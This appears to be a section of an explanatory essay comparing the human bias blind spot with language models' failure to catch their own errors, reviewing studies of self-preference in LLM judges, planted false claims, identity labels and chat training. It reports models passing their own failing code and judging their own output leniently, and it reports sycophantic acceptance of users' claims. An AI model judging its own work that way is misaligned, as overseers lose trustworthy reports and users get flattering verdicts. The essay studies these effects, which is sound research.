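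### Models and their own errors

The human finding concerns ratings of bias, while most of the findings on models concern the correction of errors. Rating one's own halo effect from 1 to 7 has little in common with fixing 5 × 16 = 96. The experiments on selective laziness are a closer match, because the people in them judged a particular argument for a right or wrong answer. An argument by analogy would therefore be stronger if it started from those experiments rather than from the bias blind spot, but it would apply mostly to slips. Even for slips the match is imperfect, because people also saw a rival answer and most of the models didn't.

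Another weakness is that experimenters planted most of the errors. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examines errors that models made on their own. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 coding problems, and the researchers ran each program on a set of tests. The models then judged, test by test, whether their own and the other models' programs would pass.

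GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 per cent of its own failures but only 2 per cent of the failures of models from other families. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 30 and 17 per cent. Eight of the twelve models were significantly more lenient towards their own failures. The pattern was much weaker for simple writing instructions such as "no commas", where only two models showed a significant difference.

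A model that programs well fails mainly on hard problems, where failures are also hard to spot, and that alone could make it look lenient towards its own programs. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared programs that had failed the same test. On the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's. So the claim about models holds for natural errors too, at least for some strong models judging code. But the judges saw each program in a fresh prompt that didn't name its author, so the apparent author can't explain the gap.

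### Whether the causes match

#### The introspection illusion

People look for bias in their own thoughts, find none, and trust the result. A model's chain of reasoning is the nearest thing it has to such thoughts, and models do seem to give it special weight. Chen, Su and colleagues took arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and planted a false claim in the conversation. When the claim was in the model's own reasoning, the model adopted it in its final answer 83 per cent of the time. When the same claim came from a user, a calculator or the memory block, the model adopted it at most 3.3 per cent of the time, no more often than when nothing was planted.

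(The 83 per cent is hard to square with their audit experiment, in which the same model reached the right answer 77 per cent of the time despite a false claim in its reasoning. The choice of problems and the wording of the request may account for some of the difference.)

This resembles the human illusion in that a thought counts for more when it is one's own. Unlike a person's thoughts, however, a model's chain of reasoning is text that anyone can read or move to another part of the conversation. Trust in its own reasoning also cannot explain why GPT-5 was lenient towards its own programs, because it judged them without the reasoning that had produced them.

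#### Naive realism

People who think they see things as they are will judge everyone else's views by their own. A model that checks an answer by solving the problem again also uses its own solution as the standard, but without any belief about its own objectivity. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote a program, it may misread it the same way when it works out what the program should do. Its own program will then match the behavior it worked out, while a program with a different fault won't.

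Of the human causes, this one most closely matches a model's behaviour, and it amounts to the shared bias described in the previous section. However, it does not support relabelling, because a model that misreads the problem will still misread it when told that a stranger wrote the program.

#### Self-enhancement

People like to think well of themselves, and a model that favours its own answers seems to do the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 report by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. This is only a correlation, and *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* offers another explanation. A model may rate a certain style highly, and so both write in that style and favour answers that use it.

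A model's preference for its own answers may also be deserved. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a "gold" score that stands in for the answer's true quality. A judge can still favour a worse answer because it can't tell which one is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated that uncertainty from self-preference. They measured how likely a judge was to prefer its own wrong answer to a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again.

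On a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5 per cent chance of winning a comparison and other models' wrong answers about 35.2 per cent, so it was a poor judge of questions it couldn't answer rather than biased towards itself. Qwen2.5-72B did favour itself, giving its own wrong answers 62.0 per cent and other models' about 42.7. Across 37,448 comparisons, accounting for poor judgement left only about a tenth of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

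Results varied widely around that average. In 44 per cent of the experiments, no self-preference remained or the models were harsher on themselves, while several larger models kept a substantial bias. Results were similar, though less precise, when the comparison was restricted to other models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. So the judge's agreement with its own conclusion probably doesn't fully explain the remaining bias.

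#### Predictable text

The rival account is that models favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

If a model gives each token in a text a probability of one in four, the text has a perplexity of 4 for that model. A model's own output tends to have a low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing likely tokens.

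*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that almost all the models it tested preferred the response with the lower perplexity, whether or not one of the two responses was their own. If perplexity fully explains self-preference, a model favours its own text because that text is more predictable to it, and it would favour equally predictable text by another writer just as much.

Newer evidence is less favourable to this account. Pombal and colleagues found that leniency towards a model's own answers was related more to whether the model recognised them than to perplexity. In the coding test, the judges with public weights were 1.88 times as likely to pass their own failing programs as other models' when they recognised the programs as theirs, and 0.72 times as likely when they didn't. Recognition may still not be the cause, because a program typical of a model might be easier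 for it to recognise and also contain the mistakes it is most prone to make.

Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference with writing style removed. Ten recent models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. The models then judged all the selections, scoring them from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model had recognisable habits, and a simple classifier could match selections to models 51 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. Yet self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges whose scores barely varied.

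The paper concludes that familiarity isn't an important cause in its setting, because each model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But the paper infers that familiarity from the models' habits. Every selection used sentences from the same list in shuffled order, so the differences in perplexity between selections may have been small.

#### Labels alone

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored about equally without being told their source. They then told the judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Varying the labels this way allowed them to distinguish between several explanations of self-preference.

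| If the judge favours | Labelling its own answer as another model's should |
|---|---|
| Better answers | Change nothing |
| Answers that share its mistakes | Change nothing |
| Predictable text | Change nothing |
| Text it recognises as its own | Change little, if it recognises the text anyway |
| Whatever the prompt says is its own | Lower the score |

Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's, and the true source made practically no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with no label, six of them raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other.

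Stating who wrote a text can by itself affect its ratings, at least for questions of taste, although it hardly changed the ratings of patches in Khullar and colleagues' experiment. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points out of 10 and lowered feasibility scores. The small overall increase is consistent with Khullar and colleagues' result.

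#### Changing who the model is

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, co-authored by Banaji, changes the model's identity instead of the author of the text. Models accessed through a developer interface (API) don't always receive their own name, so the researchers could give a model either its real name or a rival's. They then asked it to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of two models.

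| What GPT-4o was using or told | Pairings that favoured GPT over Claude |
|---|---|
| The public website | 90% |
| The API, with no name given | 51% |
| The API, "you are ChatGPT" | 91% |
| The API, told it was Claude | 0.4% |

The models showed a preference for the name that the prompt assigned them, even when it belonged to an invented model called Kingo. The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce a preference for ChatGPT, so mentioning a name isn't enough. With no identity assigned, the models still paired words such as "me" with pleasant words.

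The identity also affected decisions, but less strongly. With Gemini as its identity, GPT-4o rated a medical chatbot's safety at 5.12 out of 7 if Gemini powered it and 4.57 if GPT did. With ChatGPT as its identity, it gave ratings of 4.61 and 4.77.

This is the best evidence that something in a model can have the same effect as self-enhancement in people. It needn't be a motive, since a model could have learned to associate "me" with "good" from human writing. The researchers argue that the model isn't merely role-playing, because instructions to be neutral made almost no difference, but a model playing ChatGPT might not apply those instructions to a word game.

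The experiments measure liking, though, and the blind spot concerns errors. When GPT-4o is told it is Claude, it prefers Claude but still makes GPT-4o's mistakes. That suggests a direct test of whether self-enhancement makes models overlook their errors. If it does, GPT-4o should find more of its own errors when it is told it is Claude and the answer is labeled as ChatGPT's. If it finds no more than it does without these changes, liking and error detection are separate, and the human motive has no useful counterpart here.

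#### The wording of the question

Mandel and colleagues suspect that part of the human gap comes from telling people that a bias is common and then asking them about themselves. A similar effect could explain why models predicted less misconduct for "you" than for AI agents in general. Their training text contains many statements about how AI systems in general fail, but fewer about the model answering. This could affect self-ratings, but it can't explain why a model overlooks an incorrect sum.

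### Remedies and causes

Even if a bias had exactly the same causes in people and models, a remedy that works for people might not work for models. Some remedies work for both largely regardless of the cause, because they supply the correct answer or remove the information that triggers the bias. An atlas corrects a bad estimate of the Danube's length whether a person or a model made it. Hiding an applicant's race prevents both from reacting to it, though they may have acquired the bias in different ways.

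Even if people and models both trust their own reasoning too much, the same remedy may not work for both. Students who read an article about the limits of introspection no longer showed the blind spot in their ratings, but Qwen2.5-72B named fewer errors after a general warning than after a request to audit its reasoning. The students' remedy depends on applying a general warning to a particular judgement, which a model may not be able to do even if it has the same fault.

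The label experiment also illustrates how a remedy can appear to transfer from people to models without doing so. Judges gave their own selections an average of 4.92 when the label was "own" and 4.50 when it was "another language model". Other models' selections fell by about the same amount, from 4.91 to 4.48, so what could look like stricter self-criticism was harsher scoring regardless of the true source. Because the task had no right answer, the experiment can't show whether the judges also became more accurate. Some models also don't need to be told that a selection came from another model. Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores under the "own" label, but its scores under the "other" label were about the same as with no label, so leaving out the author would have removed the inflation.

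### Polished writing or chat roles

The competing explanations for the models' gap are more useful for finding remedies than the causes of the human bias are. Tsui argues that models inherit the gap from polished human writing and people's preference for it, and that synthetic training data also passes the gap on. Chen, Su and colleagues attribute it to how chat training teaches models to handle roles.

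Both accounts predict that models will correct users more readily than themselves, so observing this gap alone doesn't show which account is right. The accounts predict different results on other tests.

| Test | If polished writing is the cause | If chat roles are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add "Wait" to the model's own turn | The gap shrinks | The gap stays, since the role is the same |
| Shift only the model's internal record of the role | Little changes | The gap shrinks |
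| Compare roles before any chat training | The model rarely corrects itself in any role | The roles make little difference |

Tsui's experiments support each account on one of the first two tests. Adding "Wait" nearly closed the gap, and shifting the internal record of the role closed part of it. The two interventions also seem to work in different ways, which a single cause would have difficulty explaining. Adding "Wait" moved the activations towards the user's role by an average of only 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.01 in Qwen2.5-7B, on the scale Tsui used for the shift, where the clearest results came at strengths up to 3.

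Tsui trained a model on examples of correction, and the result further supports the polished-writing account. More than 98 per cent of the examples weren't about maths, yet the gap shrank on maths problems, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correction. Chat roles could still be a cause, because the examples also gave the model practice in disputing what it had said in its own turn.

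Evidence from models without chat training is incomplete. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that the ability to recover from them appears early in pre-training and improves steadily. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a model with only pre-training reflected on its own reasoning in about 0.6 per cent of cases on competition maths. So models have some ability to correct errors before they learn to chat but rarely use it unprompted, as one would expect if most of the text they learned from was already finished. Neither paper compares the same error in different roles, which would be the most useful comparison.

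Chat training makes models rely less on text under the assistant label and more on text from the user, according to *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025). The text in that study was false, so the trained models were more likely to accept misinformation from users. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) likewise found that models without such training almost never followed cues such as a suggested answer. In four of five model families, the versions without chat training changed their answers on 0.2 to 4 per cent as many question pairs as the trained versions did.

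Chat training thus seems to make models more responsive to users, which can mean correcting them or giving in to them. A model will reject 1 + 1 = 3 from a user because the error is obvious. If an answer is plausible and the model is unsure, it might accept the answer more readily when it comes from a user. The surrounding instructions also affect whether a model accepts a claim. In Chen, Su and colleagues' experiment with planted claims, adding one sentence telling Qwen to treat the memory block as true raised its acceptance of false claims from 3.3 to 70 per cent.

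*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a third origin, the way errors carry forward through a model's attention (the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones) as it writes. If so, the remedy would be to interrupt the spread of the error. But a false claim in a user's message is also among the earlier tokens, so this explanation needs to account for why it matters so much whether an error is in the user's message or the model's own output.

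None of these origins, not even the one that starts with human writing, is a human cause of the bias blind spot. Someone writing a proof may cross out three false starts before producing a clean copy. A model trained on the clean copy gets no examples of those corrections. Its gap would then come from people hiding how often they correct themselves, not from their failure to notice their own faults. The remedy would be to train models on drafts with the corrections left in, which would not help a person who has already made them.
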